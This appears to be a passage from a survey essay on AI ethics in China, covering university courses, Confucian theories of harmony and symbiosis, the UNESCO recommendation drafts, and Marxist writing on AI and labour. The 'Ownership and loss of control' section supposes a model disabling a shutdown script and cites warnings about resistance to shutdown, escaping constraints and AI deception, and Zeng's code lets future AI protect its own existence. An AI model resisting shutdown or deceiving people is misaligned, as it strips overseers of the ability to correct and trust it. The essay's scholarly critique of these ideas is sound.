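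Another class at the university, *Introduction to Foundation Models* (2025), covers alignment in lecture 19, after lectures on how to adapt and run models efficiently. It presents two standard methods. In one, a model learns from examples of good answers. In the other, people compare the model's answers and it learns to produce the kind they prefer. The course thus treats alignment as one more stage in building a useful product. Students learn a skill that safety researchers need, but they may not learn why some people worry that these methods might fail on much more capable systems.

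A course at the University of Hong Kong expects students to be able to discuss catastrophic risks from AI, central questions in alignment and the main proposals for governing AI. It draws on philosophy and political science as well as computer science. At NYU Shanghai, Shen (2025) used part of the opening class of *Human-AI Alignment* to ask what happens if alignment fails. But Hong Kong has its own education system and NYU Shanghai is a joint venture with an American university, so neither course is good evidence of what public universities on the mainland teach.

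### AI lessons for every student

The newest courses are for students who will never build a model. On 2 April 2026 the Ministry of Education and four other bodies issued the *"AI + Education" Action Plan*, which promotes AI for uses from planning new schools to monitoring classrooms. According to Academic Jobs' *China's Ministry of Education Launches 'AI + Education' Action Plan* (2026), a report on a recruitment site, the ministry wants AI to become a basic course at all universities. The plan's Chinese text opens with four principles, including "literacy first", "application-oriented" and "AI for good" (智能向善). A course could satisfy the literacy and application principles without discussing what "good" means.

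Gou Jin and Ying Hui edited *人工智能导论*, a textbook that introduces AI to students of any subject, which Tsinghua University Press published in July 2025. The first two of its eleven chapters cover basic concepts and history. Chapters 3 to 8 explain techniques such as language processing, image recognition and speech recognition, and how to use them. Chapters 9 and 10 describe AI in industry and daily life and the uses of DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. The last chapter teaches readers to use WPS AI, an assistant built into a Chinese office program.

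The publisher's summary mentions no chapter on ethics, privacy or risk. The textbook may still include warnings about false answers or leaked data in other chapters, and other textbooks may do more. Tsinghua's own new series covers generative AI, large language models and robots, according to Tsinghua University Press, and its advertised topics are also technical.

### Whether students learn anything

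A syllabus rarely shows how many students enrolled, whether they did the reading, how the teacher handled disagreement, or whether anyone could fail the course. Reliable national figures on AI ethics courses are hard to find, and the more careful evaluations cover engineering ethics in general.

Fu (2023), in *The Development and Application of a Comprehensive Questionnaire*, designed a test for such courses and gave it to 511 students at one engineering university. Between them, the students had taken five kinds of course, including the ordinary political theory course. Fu asked the students who had taken that course whether their teachers had mentioned ethics at all. The questionnaire first covers what students thought of the course, then what they know. One question is about what comes first in an engineer's professional code, with choices including economic benefits, technical innovation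 and public safety. The last part has two cases, one about a job offer and one about a waste landfill, with four questions to answer in writing.

Fu's design is more demanding than a satisfaction survey because students have to apply what they learned. It also compares a separate ethics course with a few remarks in a political theory class, which can help a university decide how to meet the national requirement. But results from one university cannot represent the whole country, and neither case involves software. The job-offer case first appeared in a 1992 American work, which is consistent with the complaint about old examples.

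In *The Application Study of Engineering and Science Issues Test*, Luo, DeWitt and Kamaruddin studied whether a course called "Scientific Ethics and Academic Integrity" affected postgraduates' moral reasoning, using a test that asks people to judge dilemmas from engineering and science. The course significantly improved the students' moral judgment and awareness. Scores also differed with work experience and with where students came from. The study was a quasi-experiment, without random assignment to groups, so some of the gain may reflect differences between the groups. Answering written dilemmas also carries no risk, so a classroom test cannot measure how many graduates would object to an unsafe product if they might lose a bonus or a job.

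## Confucian arguments and their trace in policy

The University of Science and Technology of China recommends two philosophy books to students of AI ethics, both by Europeans. Confucian ideas about AI appear more often in essays, in proposed codes for robots and future AI, and in a few phrases of official documents. Fung and Etienne treat those phrases as a key to understanding China's whole approach. Whether the ideas are sound is a separate question from whether they have changed any policy. The best evidence of influence comes from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, where the word "harmony" was added to a draft text on AI ethics in 2020 and was gone by 2021.

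### Harmony, *ren*, ritual and role

Confucianism is a tradition of thought about ethics and government that began with Confucius (551–479 BCE), whose followers collected his sayings in the *Analects*. In *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, Di Toro (2026) explains how scholars apply Confucianism's main ideas to AI.

The philosopher Li Chenyang describes harmony (*he* or *hexie*) as a continuing process of balancing and reconciling differences, often with some tension. It does not require everyone to agree. In the *Analects*, the noble person harmonises with others without conforming to them, while the petty person conforms without harmonising. An old Chinese comparison likens harmony to soup, which needs different ingredients because nobody would eat water seasoned with water.

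*Ren*, or humaneness, is written with a character that combines "person" and "two". Confucians hold that people become humane only through their dealings with others. Filial piety, the love and respect that children owe their parents, is the root of *ren*. From there concern spreads to other people and then to things, growing weaker with distance. Scholars call this "graded love".

Ritual (*li*) covers everything from ceremonies to ordinary manners. People turn good conduct into habit by practising the right forms. Roles determine what people owe each other. The five basic relationships are those between ruler and official, father and son, husband and wife, older and younger brother, and friends. Di Toro describes all five as hierarchical, but each side has duties to the other. A son must respect his father, and the father must love, raise and educate his son.

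### Zeng Yi's case for symbiosis

The Beijing AI Principles, whose main author was Zeng Yi, contain a clause on human-machine symbiosis, the idea that people and AI should live together to the benefit of both. Zhu (2022), in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, traces the clause to the traditional philosophy of harmony and quotes a 2019 interview in which Zeng gave his reasons for it.

Zeng observes that many AI principles are human-centred. In his view, they poorly describe how people relate to nature. They also cover only what AI systems should do, not how people should change. That may be right for a tool, but a future AI might become self-conscious or a moral agent, which could be responsible for its own actions. Human-centred principles would then be based on a mistaken view of AI. Zeng therefore calls the human-centred approach "somewhat short-sighted" and wants people to prepare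 to change too.

In 2023 Zeng and two colleagues turned this into a code, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*. It sets out duties for a future society with at least nine forms of life, from plants to digital copies of people. AI at or above the human level should match or exceed people in empathy, obey the law, and neither harm people nor stand by while they come to harm. It may protect its own existence as long as this endangers nobody else. People should respect the AI's privacy, check what they build, and not do to AI what they would not want AI to do to them. They should not threaten the survival of such AI for humanity's overall benefit unless coexistence poses an extreme risk to human existence. Nearly all of today's AI falls outside these protections because the *Principles* class it as lifeless "machine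 intelligence" that exists to serve.

The drafters defend this generosity on practical grounds, arguing that if people cannot live in harmony with animals and plants, AI that outgrows human intelligence is less likely to live in harmony with people. They also expect superintelligence to surpass humans in social intelligence, and so probably in empathy and altruism. In a later set of slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng adds that aligning AI with human values is not enough, because human values will also have to adapt.

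The weakest step is from intelligence to altruism. Like a skilled fraudster, an AI could be excellent at working out what people feel and have no wish to help them. The exception for extreme risk also leaves the main safety problem open, since it does not specify who would decide that the risk had become extreme, or whether people could still act by then. In Zeng's defence, the argument is conditional. He does not claim that present systems deserve rights, and his code requires future ones to accept legal and other constraints.

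How Confucian this is remains debatable. The rule about not doing to AI what people would not want done to themselves follows a saying in the *Analects*. But the duties not to harm people, not to stand by while they are harmed, and to protect one's own existence closely resemble Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from 1940s American science fiction.

### Song Bing's explanation of Chinese calm

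In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Song tries to explain why people in China have panicked less than people in the West about AI as a threat to human existence. She directs the Berggruen Institute's China centre and has edited a book of essays on AI by Chinese philosophers.

Song's main argument is that people who see humans as separate from nature and above it have the most to lose from a more capable machine, and that China's three main traditions do not hold this view. Confucians place humanity between heaven and earth, with a duty to help both flourish. Daoists stress the unity of humans and nature, and Buddhists regard all sentient beings as equal. Song adds that Daoist stories are full of immortals, so a digital super-being would not be a new kind of figure. She concludes that these traditions have probably made people calmer about AI.

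She adds two further reasons. The first is that the *Book of Changes*, a classic that both Confucians and Daoists use, presents constant change as normal, including upheaval. The second is that in all three traditions people are expected to examine themselves first. On that view, AI's makers are a greater danger than the machine, and they cannot build a moral AI unless they are ethically responsible themselves.

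Some of Song's observations count against the explanation. She acknowledges that human-centred thinking is widespread in industrialising China, where it ought to produce the same fears as elsewhere. She also reports that many Chinese philosophers doubt that machines will exceed human intelligence. That doubt would calm people of any tradition, and it has become harder to maintain as AI has improved. Above all, she finds that Confucian scholars, who know the texts best, seem to be the most alarmed about AI, because of what it may do to the family.

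The classics also do not settle whether AI is natural. Song writes that AI is not a "natural" development and that respect for natural ways of life should therefore guide and sometimes suppress it. The American philosopher Roger Ames discussed why robotics is natural in the Berggruen Institute's 2020 online lecture *Confucian Commonsense Meets the AI Revolution*.

A national culture is a poor guide to what individuals think. Zhu found that Chinese scholars who write about far-future AI disagree sharply, with some defending human-centred ethics and others rejecting it. Fung and Etienne offer other reasons for a positive public mood, including trust in the government, favourable media coverage and little exposure to dystopian science fiction. They connect some of that trust to Confucian respect for the heads of state and family. But they also say that Japan, which has a similar Buddhist and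 Confucian heritage, has low trust in government and a "doomsday malaise". Since 2024, TC260 and scientists such as Andrew Yao have warned publicly that AI might escape human control, a shift that the classical texts cannot explain because they did not change.

### JeeLoo Liu's rules for robots

Zeng and Song mostly discuss how people should regard AI. JeeLoo Liu, a philosopher in California, asks how engineers should design a robot that lives among people. According to Di Toro, Liu thinks such a robot needs a moral standard, but that it would be dangerous to have it choose whatever most benefits society, because it could then ignore justice, kindness, its responsibilities and the relationships between the people involved. Liu prefers virtue ethics, which begins with the character of a good agent, and chooses the Confucian version because it pays attention to relationships. Programmers would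 create an environment in which the robot learns to act acceptably.

Liu also gives her robots rules. An early version of her code had three. A robot must first fulfil its assigned role. It should avoid doing what people would most dislike if it has another option. It must also help people become morally better, unless this conflicts with the other two. The seventh rule of a longer 2023 code is to help people in "their pursuit of moral improvement".

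Roles make the code practical because a teaching robot and a hospital robot should behave differently, and an engineer can write down what each is for. However, a manufacturer or an owner will usually assign the role, and a robot assigned to watch workers for signs of laziness could fulfil that role perfectly. The rule on moral improvement might restrain such a robot, but in the early version the role takes precedence over that rule.

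Another difficulty is whether a machine can have virtues at all. Li Chenyang suggests giving AI used in care a "heart" (*xin*), the organ that Chinese philosophers associate with both thought and feeling. Di Toro doubts that this makes sense for something with no body, and asks how a being without feelings could have empathy. Li also draws on Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE who thought human nature was bad, to avoid the problem. Xunzi held that strict rules and education make people moral, so morality is artificial even in humans. An engineer who follows him can concentrate on effective rules and leave aside the robot's inner life. This approach is more feasible, but it gives up much of what attracted Liu to virtue ethics.

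### A robot for an ageing father

Suppose a daughter works in Shenzhen and her widowed father lives alone in a distant village. She visits him every month until she buys a robot that lifts him out of bed, reminds him to take his medicine and talks to him in the evenings. Now she visits twice a year. He is safer, and she has more time.

In the *Analects*, Confucius complains that people call it filial to feed their parents, when they feed their dogs and horses too. Respect makes care filial, and the duty belongs to the child, so a robot cannot take it over. According to Di Toro, contemporary thinkers tend to leave filial piety off their lists of values for AI because it depends on family ties and emotions.

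This is the sort of machine that alarms the Confucian scholars Song describes. They worry about the daughter as well as the father's loneliness. If people learn humaneness by looking after their parents, a daughter who hands over that work loses the practice and may become less humane towards everyone else. Gan Chunsong, a Beijing philosopher, made a related argument about education in 2019. He argued that people learn to live with others through the joy and frustration of learning and through a bond with a teacher, none of which a machine can supply. He also fears that biotechnology will weaken blood ties and traditional family roles.

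If the father has told the robot not to bother his daughter, Liu's early rules would have it stay silent, though perhaps a Confucian would want otherwise. The robot's role is to look after the father, and the better it does so, the easier it becomes for the daughter to stay away. The rule on moral improvement suggests that the robot should encourage her to visit, for instance by telling her that he has been asking about her. But keeping his confidence is arguably part of its role, and the rules put the role first.

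Zeng's code is less helpful, because today's care robot counts as machine intelligence and the code covers duties between people and AI rather than a daughter's duties to her father. Song's principles could support either side, since a robot might be seen as a welcome companion in a world of many kinds of being or as an artificial intrusion into the natural order of family life.

There are also Confucian arguments for the robot. Di Toro reports that Zhu Qin and his co-authors think social robots could help people cultivate *ren*. If the machine does the lifting, the daughter can spend her visits talking to her father. If she cannot come, refusing the robot would leave him without care, which no Confucian rule requires. Much then depends on whether families with such robots visit less, which is a question for social scientists. Zhu found that Chinese scholars were already worried that older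 people with robot companions might see fewer people.

### From robots to language models

Liu, Li and Gan were thinking mainly of robots or AI in general when they developed these ideas. Di Toro's 2026 study brings their ideas together at a time when many people encounter AI as a chatbot. Gan's warning about handing intellectual work to machines applies more to chatbots than to anything available in 2019, because a student can now avoid the frustration of writing an essay altogether.

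Di Toro also considers whether AI could serve as a moral example. Mencius, the most influential Confucian after Confucius, taught that people help one another to be good by copying good conduct, and a well-trained model might be worth copying. A chatbot that agrees with whatever its user believes would be a poor example because, in the terms of the *Analects*, it conforms without harmonising. The deeper problem, which her title points to, is that Confucius said the noble person is not a tool, but companies sell language models as tools. She ends by leaving open whether an AI could ever develop into a noble person.

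Xia Yonghong of Beijing Normal University questions value alignment, which is central to how developers train language models. In the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, Xia proposes replacing it with "value symbiosis", based on mutual benefit and recognition. This resembles Zeng's position, although neither principle depends on a Confucian premise, and mutual recognition is better known from Hegel. All of this work is philosophical argument and does not show that a model trained on Confucian principles would behave better than any other.

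### Whose harmony?

The word "harmony" also has a political history. In 2004 President Hu Jintao began to promote a "harmonious society", and Chinese internet users soon joked that censors had "harmonised" deleted posts. Xi Jinping uses the word less, but Di Toro considers it still important in official language. Critics can therefore reasonably suspect that "harmony" in an AI document means public order.

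Defenders can reply that, by Li's definition, harmony needs differences, so a censor who removes them is enforcing conformity, which the *Analects* condemns. This defends the philosophy well, but it does not show what an official means by the word. Even sympathetic scholars disagree about what harmony means. Fung and Etienne describe it as a balance that people reach by controlling extreme passions to avoid conflict, which is much closer to Hu's slogan than to Li's creative tension.

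The three traditions also differ. Buddhist compassion extends to everything that can suffer, so it covers an AI only if the AI is sentient. Confucian love is strongest for family, which in practice favours humans over machines. Daoists may dislike technology altogether because it disturbs the natural course of things. Robin Wang, a philosopher who works on Daoism, argues that AI cannot grasp spontaneity, while Li uses Daoism to suggest that humanity's future may lie in merging with AI. Song would reply that all three traditions see humans as connected with everything else, which is true but too general to decide whether the father should have his robot.

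Much of this literature comes from outside mainland China. Liu and Wang work in California, Li in Singapore and Fung in Hong Kong, while Zhu wrote from Finland and Di Toro from Italy. Song is based in Beijing, but her essay appeared in English in the magazine of a Los Angeles institute. This doesn't weaken the arguments themselves, but it makes them poor evidence of what engineers or officials in Beijing believe. Writers who address foreigners may also tend to stress what seems distinctively Chinese. Zhu notes that the government wants more "discourse power", or influence over how the world discusses AI, and that Chinese scholars are following this aim when they join international debates.

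### The UNESCO negotiation

In March 2020 UNESCO's Director-General appointed 24 independent experts to draft a global recommendation on AI ethics. Zeng was one of them, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Supporting the Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics* (2022). The experts finished a first text by mid-May. UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) includes "Living in harmony" among its values, along with human dignity and human rights.

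The value of harmony remained in the draft after a public consultation in the summer of 2020 drew more than 50,000 comments, and the experts extended it. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2020) called the value "Living in harmony and peace" and stated that AI should not threaten harmonious coexistence with "non-humans" as well as with nature. Forty-eight member states then sent written comments, UNESCO's staff revised the draft, and representatives of 102 states negotiated online in April and June 2021. All 193 member states adopted the final text that November, but this value no longer included the word "harmony".

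| | May 2020 | September 2020 | Adopted text, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the value | Living in harmony | Living in harmony and peace | Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies |
| The "greater whole" to which every human belongs | "diminished when others are diminished" | Same wording | "thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive" |
| What people should seek | A future for the common good | Peaceful relations, consensus with others, harmony with nature | Peaceful relations, care for others and for nature |
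| What AI should not threaten | "Harmonious coexistence" of humans and nature | "Harmonious coexistence" of humans, non-humans and nature | "Coexistence" of humans, other living beings and nature |

Zhu's account of how this happened relies on a December 2021 article in the newspaper *China Science Daily*. According to the article, Zeng proposed "harmonious symbiosis" as a core value. Several experts and government representatives from Asia and Africa supported him, but others could not accept the terms "harmony" and "a community with a shared future for mankind", so the negotiators reworded the value and kept the related idea of coexistence. According to the same article, experts from various countries regarded the outcome as a real inclusion of non-Western values. Zhu concludes that Chinese ways of thinking are gaining influence over global standards.

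The drafts support part of this account. "Harmony" was in the wording of this value in 2020 and later disappeared. But neither 2020 draft used "symbiosis" in this value, so that half of Zeng's proposal had probably failed before governments saw the text. The reported objection to "shared future", a slogan of Xi's foreign policy, suggests that politics mattered more than philosophy, since a government could reject the phrase without holding any view on Confucianism.

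UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) names the countries behind many disputes, among them Russia, Iran, Singapore and Japan, but records no argument over "harmony". It does record that the United Kingdom asked where the paragraph on the "greater whole" came from, and that the answer was ubuntu, a southern African philosophy in which a person becomes a person through other people. The sentence had been under the heading of harmony since the first version of May 2020, and its original wording is very close to Archbishop Desmond Tutu's explanation of ubuntu. So the passage that best expresses human interdependence has a documented African source, though it looks Confucian.

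The text also lost its reference to the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, which both 2020 drafts had included in a list of earlier initiatives. The name matches Zeng's own vocabulary. *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, 2020) listed "Harmonious AI" as a school of thought alongside Stanford's human-centred AI and the EU's trustworthy AI. In June 2021 the negotiators moved the list of initiatives to an annex of the rapporteur's report. The annex includes every other initiative from the September draft but omits the Harmonious Principles.

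Governments also kept, by strong consensus, a provision that AI systems should not have legal personality, the status that would let them hold rights and duties of their own. This was the idea closest to Zeng's vision of AI as a member of society. Only Japan is on record as wanting to leave the question open.

The episode shows that a Chinese expert had access to the drafting, and he probably helped add a word that stayed in the draft for several months. It is weak evidence of lasting Confucian influence. The adopted text kept the ideas of interdependence and coexistence with nature, but these also had African and environmental supporters who might have secured them anyway. Zeng's most distinctive idea, a shared life between people and intelligent machines, is not in the adopted text.

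### Harmony and people-centred AI in Chinese policy

China's Ethical Norms of 2021 include harmony among their aims, together with fairness, justice and safety, and call for "harmony and friendliness" between humans and machines. Di Toro sees other Confucian influences in official texts, such as the demand for self-reflection and self-discipline in the Norms. She also connects the official principle of "AI for good" (智能向善) with Mencius, who wrote about the inclination to goodness. The wording does have that history, but "AI for Good" was already the name of a series of UN summits, which the UNESCO drafts mention, so the Chinese phrase may just be a translation.

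Zeng's criticism of human-centred principles has had much less influence on policy. The first of the 2021 Norms, to which he contributed, is that developers should be people-centred (以人为本). China's 2022 position paper on AI ethics uses the same phrase, and *China responsible on AI ethical governance* (Zeng, 2022) supported the paper. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 repeats the phrase, and in November 2025 China submitted that initiative again to a UN commission on science and technology.

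Zeng can support both people-centred AI and human-AI symbiosis without contradiction if "people-centred" means only that technology should serve the public. Di Toro points out that the EU's expert group gave human beings a moral status of "primacy", while the Chinese position paper made no such claim. Human control is harder to reconcile with symbiosis. Official texts since 2021 have required that AI always remain under human control, whereas Zeng's 2023 code would have superintelligent AI help write the laws of the society it shares with humans.

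## Marxist arguments and Party doctrine

The phrase "people-centred" in China's AI documents comes from the Communist Party, whose official ideology is Marxism. Marxism is also an academic field in China, and its scholars have written a great deal about AI. Many of them work in the schools of Marxism that teach the compulsory political courses. They mainly ask who owns AI and who gains from it. Party texts on AI seldom discuss these questions, so a Marxist-sounding phrase in a regulation may have no connection to the scholars' work.

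### Marx's terms

An agency might train an AI system on a translator's old work, use the system to write first drafts, and pay her half her former rate to correct them.

A Marxist would describe the translator's condition as alienation, in which people's own products and work come to dominate them. Her own sentences now compete with her, and software selects what she reads next. Xiao Feng (2022), in *数字技术资本化与劳动新异化*, a study of digital technology and labour, lists the four forms of alienation that Marx described, in which workers become estranged from what they make, from the process of working, from their human nature and from other people.

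Relations of production cover who owns the equipment, who works for whom and who keeps the proceeds. Here the agency owns the system. If a cooperative of translators owned the same software, the relations of production would be different. Marx therefore distinguished machinery from its use under capital, meaning wealth invested to make more wealth. In *Capital* he blamed the conflicts of the factory on that use, not on the machines themselves. The same AI system could halve the translator's pay or her working day, depending on how it is used.

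In manuscripts of 1857–58, Marx used the term "general intellect" for a society's accumulated knowledge once it has become a force of production. His examples were railways, telegraphs and automatic spinning machines. Chen, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Realization of General Intelligence*, considers AI the present form of the general intellect. A translation system fits the description because it stores the skill of thousands of people. Wen Xu (2025), in *对象化数智劳动*, an article on how companies produce large models, sees a contradiction in a private company controlling a model that is built from people's past work and serves as public infrastructure.

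In *Historical Materialist Reflections on the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the Marxism website of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Lan treats all-round human development, a Marxist goal, as the final standard for judging any technology. All-round development lets people develop many abilities instead of being tied to one job. Marx imagined someone who hunts in the morning, fishes in the afternoon and writes criticism after dinner. With a shorter working day at full pay, a translator could write a novel of her own.

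### The standard argument

Yuan Wei (2021) of Sun Yat-sen University gives an especially clear version of the usual argument in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* He argues that AI is incapable of "practice", the purposeful activity by which people change the world and themselves, because it has no purposes of its own, cannot invent anything outside its algorithm and does not know what it is doing. AlphaGo, for example, beat Lee Sedol without knowing that it was playing Go. He concludes that AI is a better machine, "machine 2.0", and cannot come to rule people.

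Yuan argues that any benefit or harm from AI comes from how people use it, which depends on who owns AI and on the values that grow up around that ownership. In his account, companies under capitalism use AI for profit, so they dismiss workers, widen the gap between rich and poor and sell private data, while rival states build AI into weapons. Under socialism, he argues, production serves society, and workers whose jobs disappear gain free time. Yuan accepts that people in a socialist country could still use AI to commit crimes, but he considers such risks smaller and controllable. He concludes that China's system has "fundamentally" resolved the major risks.

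Liu Haijun (2021) draws on *Capital* to reach a similar conclusion in *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论*. Liu argues that AI saves labour but causes unemployment, creates wealth but increases inequality, and extends people's powers but leaves them enslaved to things. Liu holds that only public ownership can end these paradoxes.

Private companies own many of China's leading models, so the argument needs another step to apply there. Lan adds it by crediting the Chinese system with "harnessing" capital. In Lan's account, the state lets private investment drive innovation but uses public ownership, regulation and redistribution to stop investors from dominating society. In *Limits and Validity of Labour Emancipation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo (2025) give the example of a national programme that links data centres in western China with demand in the east, partly over a network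 run by the state-owned company China Mobile. They see this as breaking capital's monopoly on core technology, though the example concerns cables and computing power, not the models themselves.

Liu and Li's other examples are less convincing. They present Facebook as a private monopoly and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has published much of its technology, as part of collective resistance to capital. But DeepSeek is also a private company, and Facebook's owner, Meta, has published models too. Liu and Li concede that large companies can absorb open-source work and keep control.

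### The dispute over the "new alienation"

In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Alienation of Human Beings* (2022), the philosopher Sun Weiping of Shanghai University departs from the standard argument by describing AI itself as an alien force. Sun argues that because all of society now depends on AI, people are becoming the "vassals" and "slaves" of a fast-moving intelligent system. The "digital poor" lose their work and then their place in the economy, which leaves their lives empty. They may be worse off than Marx's factory workers, whose employers at least needed them.

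Sun also treats intelligent machines as a threat to the human position, because robots blur the boundary between people and machines and put in doubt what a human being is and whether people are still the ones who act. Sun shares the goal of all-round development and wants a better society, but thinks people must also evolve, together with the machines. This view is closer to Zeng Yi's symbiosis than to Yuan's account of AI as a tool in the wrong hands.

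Wang Shuixing (2022) of Jiangxi Normal University replied in *人工智能与马克思人的本质的"新确证"* that AI is a "new confirmation" of human nature, because it displays human creativity and can free people from drudgery. Wang groups Sun's theory with "doomsday" talk about the end of humanity and warns Chinese scholars against blindly following Western academic discourse. Marx wrote that the hand mill produced feudal society and the steam mill industrial capitalism. Wang adds that an "intelligent mill" will produce socialism and communism. Wang's complaint about Western discourse does not address Sun's argument, and Wang admits that AI alone will not remove alienation. Xiao takes a middle position, keeping the phrase "new alienation" but blaming capitalist use of AI and expecting socialist use to remedy it.

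In an earlier article, *人工智能的马克思劳动价值论审思* (2021), Wang starts from Marx's labour theory of value, which holds that only human labour creates new value. Wang writes that anyone who accepts that AI could fully replace human labour must reject this theory, and with it the foundations of classical Marxism. That may explain why a Marxist would resist the idea, but it is not evidence about what machines can do. Chen avoids this conflict by drawing on Marx's own manuscripts, where Marx predicts that free time will replace labour time as the measure of wealth once machines do most of the work.

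Opinions also varied at a seminar the Academy of Social Sciences held in April 2025, described in Marxism Research Network's *The First 2025 Young Scholars Symposium of the Academy of Marxism* (2025). Ren Limei, a Marxist scholar at the academy, said the future direction of AI could only be socialism. The economist Xu Haoqing used an ordinary model of production to argue that AI's power to create jobs was gradually overtaking its power to replace them. Liu Yongmou of Renmin University warned that human-machine symbiosis does not mean both sides win, and wanted ethical limits in place before the risks become obvious.

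### Ownership and loss of control

Yuan's claim that AI cannot rule people has held up poorly. He wrote it before ChatGPT, and models have since done much that he thought impossible. Even if he is right that they lack purposes and understanding, people could still lose control of them. A model trained to finish its tasks might disable a script that would shut it down partway through one, even without understanding what it was doing. The same training could have the same result in a state laboratory.

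Official bodies do not follow Yuan here either. TC260's 2026 framework counts resistance to shutdown among the risks inherent in the technology, a category that Yuan's argument rules out. *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published a warning in November 2026 that frontier models show signs of escaping human constraints.

Ownership could still affect how likely this is. A company racing its competitors has reasons to cut testing short, while a public owner could decide to wait. Marxists can also reply that engineers choose what a model learns to pursue, and that their employers' interests shape the choice. This is a good explanation of why people might build dangerous systems, but a weaker defence of public ownership in one country, because states also compete with each other. Lan describes a "new round of international competition" over AI, in which a public laboratory could be under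 as much pressure as a private one.

Marx and Engels offer a better starting point. In a passage that Lan quotes, they describe people's own product turning into a power above them and "eluding our control". They were writing about the division of labour, which isn't conscious, so on their account something can escape control without being conscious. Lan applies the passage to private property and concludes that humanity is "fully capable" of directing AI, but the passage would support a more cautious conclusion just as well.

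Some newer work is more cautious. In *基于马克思的"机器体系"叙事逻辑建构智能时代新型人机关系*, Wang Yaqi (2026) still calls AI an artefact but accepts that its intelligence creates uncertainties that people must guard against. In *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm Facing the Dilemma of Reverse Value Alignment*, Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue (2026) reject the view that AI is merely a tool. They fear that values could start to pass from machines to people, beginning with deception by the AI and ending in a kind of colonisation. Sun also works in the student affairs department of a university Party committee, so holding a Party post evidently does not rule out distrust of AI.

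### A delivery rider in Wuhan

Xiao uses the term "transparent labour" for work in which digital systems constantly monitor workers. The job of a meal-delivery rider in Wuhan resembles this. An app assigns his orders, times each trip and may cut his pay when he is late. He owns his scooter, but a private company owns the app and the data.

Wang Shuixing's 2022 article is much more favourable to platform work. Wang counts the gig and platform economies among the sources of "free labour" and welcomes their merging of work with leisure. Liu and Li say the same merging lets companies extend unpaid work without limit, although they are writing mainly about ordinary users, whose clicks produce valuable data. A rider who can choose when to log in has some of the freedom Wang describes, but the app's deadlines take much of it away.

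His case is hard to reconcile with the standard argument that capitalist use of technology causes alienation. Either China has a great deal of capitalist use, or alienation has other causes too. A writer can avoid choosing between these explanations by discussing only capitalism. The journal that published Xiao's article put it under the heading "Critique of contemporary capitalism". Yang's *The Distribution Paradox of Capitalist Intelligentization and Its Alternatives* describes how AI reduces the demand for labour, holds down wages and shrinks workers' share of income. A private platform in Wuhan would have the same reasons to replace its riders.

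Marxists usually reply that China is at an early stage of socialism, in which the state both permits and restrains private capital. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms are some evidence of restraint. They require platforms that dispatch workers to protect workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that set workers' orders and hours. Lan also calls for better unemployment insurance and income support for people in flexible jobs, which suggests that existing protection is inadequate. The Marxist reply makes the theory easier to test, because the result no longer depends on what the system is called. If riders' pay and hours improve, the state is restraining capital, though a capitalist country with strong labour laws might do as well or better.

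### The Party's formulas

Party doctrine consists largely of set phrases that leaders approve and officials repeat. Scholars argue openly about alienation, but they would rarely dispute one of Xi's phrases.

"People-centred" translates two Party formulas. The older one, *yi ren wei ben* (以人为本), became prominent under Hu Jintao and appears in the AI ethics documents. Xi's version, *yi renmin wei zhongxin* (以人民为中心), refers to "the people", the collective in whose name the Party governs. Regulators cannot use either formula to resolve a conflict between the interests of the people and those of one person. Marx and Engels set a more demanding standard in the *Communist Manifesto*, where they made the free development of each person the condition for the free development of all.

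"Balancing development and security" (统筹发展和安全) means pursuing growth and *anquan* together, without deciding which should give way. Officials can cite it to promote AI or to restrict it. The phrase does not mention class or ownership. In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies included a close variant in their final, binding measures on generative AI. Article 3 gives equal weight to development and security, wording that was absent from the stricter April draft. Because the phrase could also have justified a strict text, it probably reflected the compromise behind the softer final version rather than causing it.

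In *The Internal Logic of Intelligent Society, a Community with a Shared Future*, Wang Shuixing connects Xi's slogan of a "community with a shared future for mankind" to Marx by arguing that production is now advanced enough to give everyone a dignified life, so what matters is how people apply AI. This argument is a reason to share AI's benefits between countries, but not a reason to prefer any particular treaty or organisation.

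Doctrinal phrases also appear in research grants. Shanghai's education commission and an education foundation funded a project by Liu Weibing on how AI promotes the liberation of labour "from the perspective of Chinese-style modernisation", the Party's name for its own path of development. Liu and Li acknowledge the grant in a 2025 article. They write mostly about how AI deepens exploitation, but in the last main section they praise the people-centred approach and the state's ability to mobilise resources. They end by agreeing with the premise of the grant's title, that AI promotes liberation. This does not prove that the funding determined their conclusion, since Liu had already asked in a 2022 article whether AI would liberate labour.

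### Marxist and Confucian traces compared

Official AI texts use Party formulas far more than Marxist theory or Confucian-sounding language. Very few phrases in them come from Marxist theory. The most likely example is "robot alienation" (机器人异化) in the 2017 national plan, but it appears beside safety supervision, which suggests that it refers to robots going wrong rather than to workers suffering. Confucian-sounding language is slightly more common than Marxist theory, with "harmony" and a few related phrases.

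Marxist language is especially prominent in funding and academic posts. Yuan and Wang Shuixing both held national social science grants with Marxist titles. In *人工智能的民生伦理审视* (2021), Li Mi concludes that AI brings "evil" under capitalism and "good" under Chinese socialism. A Beijing centre for the study of Xi Jinping Thought funded the work through a project on Xi's statements about people's livelihoods. Schools of Marxism employ such authors even at specialised institutions, such as the medical university in Shandong where Wang Yaqi works. Zhao Le and Mi Huaquan, who wrote *人类智能文明新形态* (2025), work at a school of Marxism in Chengdu and a laboratory for a large model devoted to ideological education.

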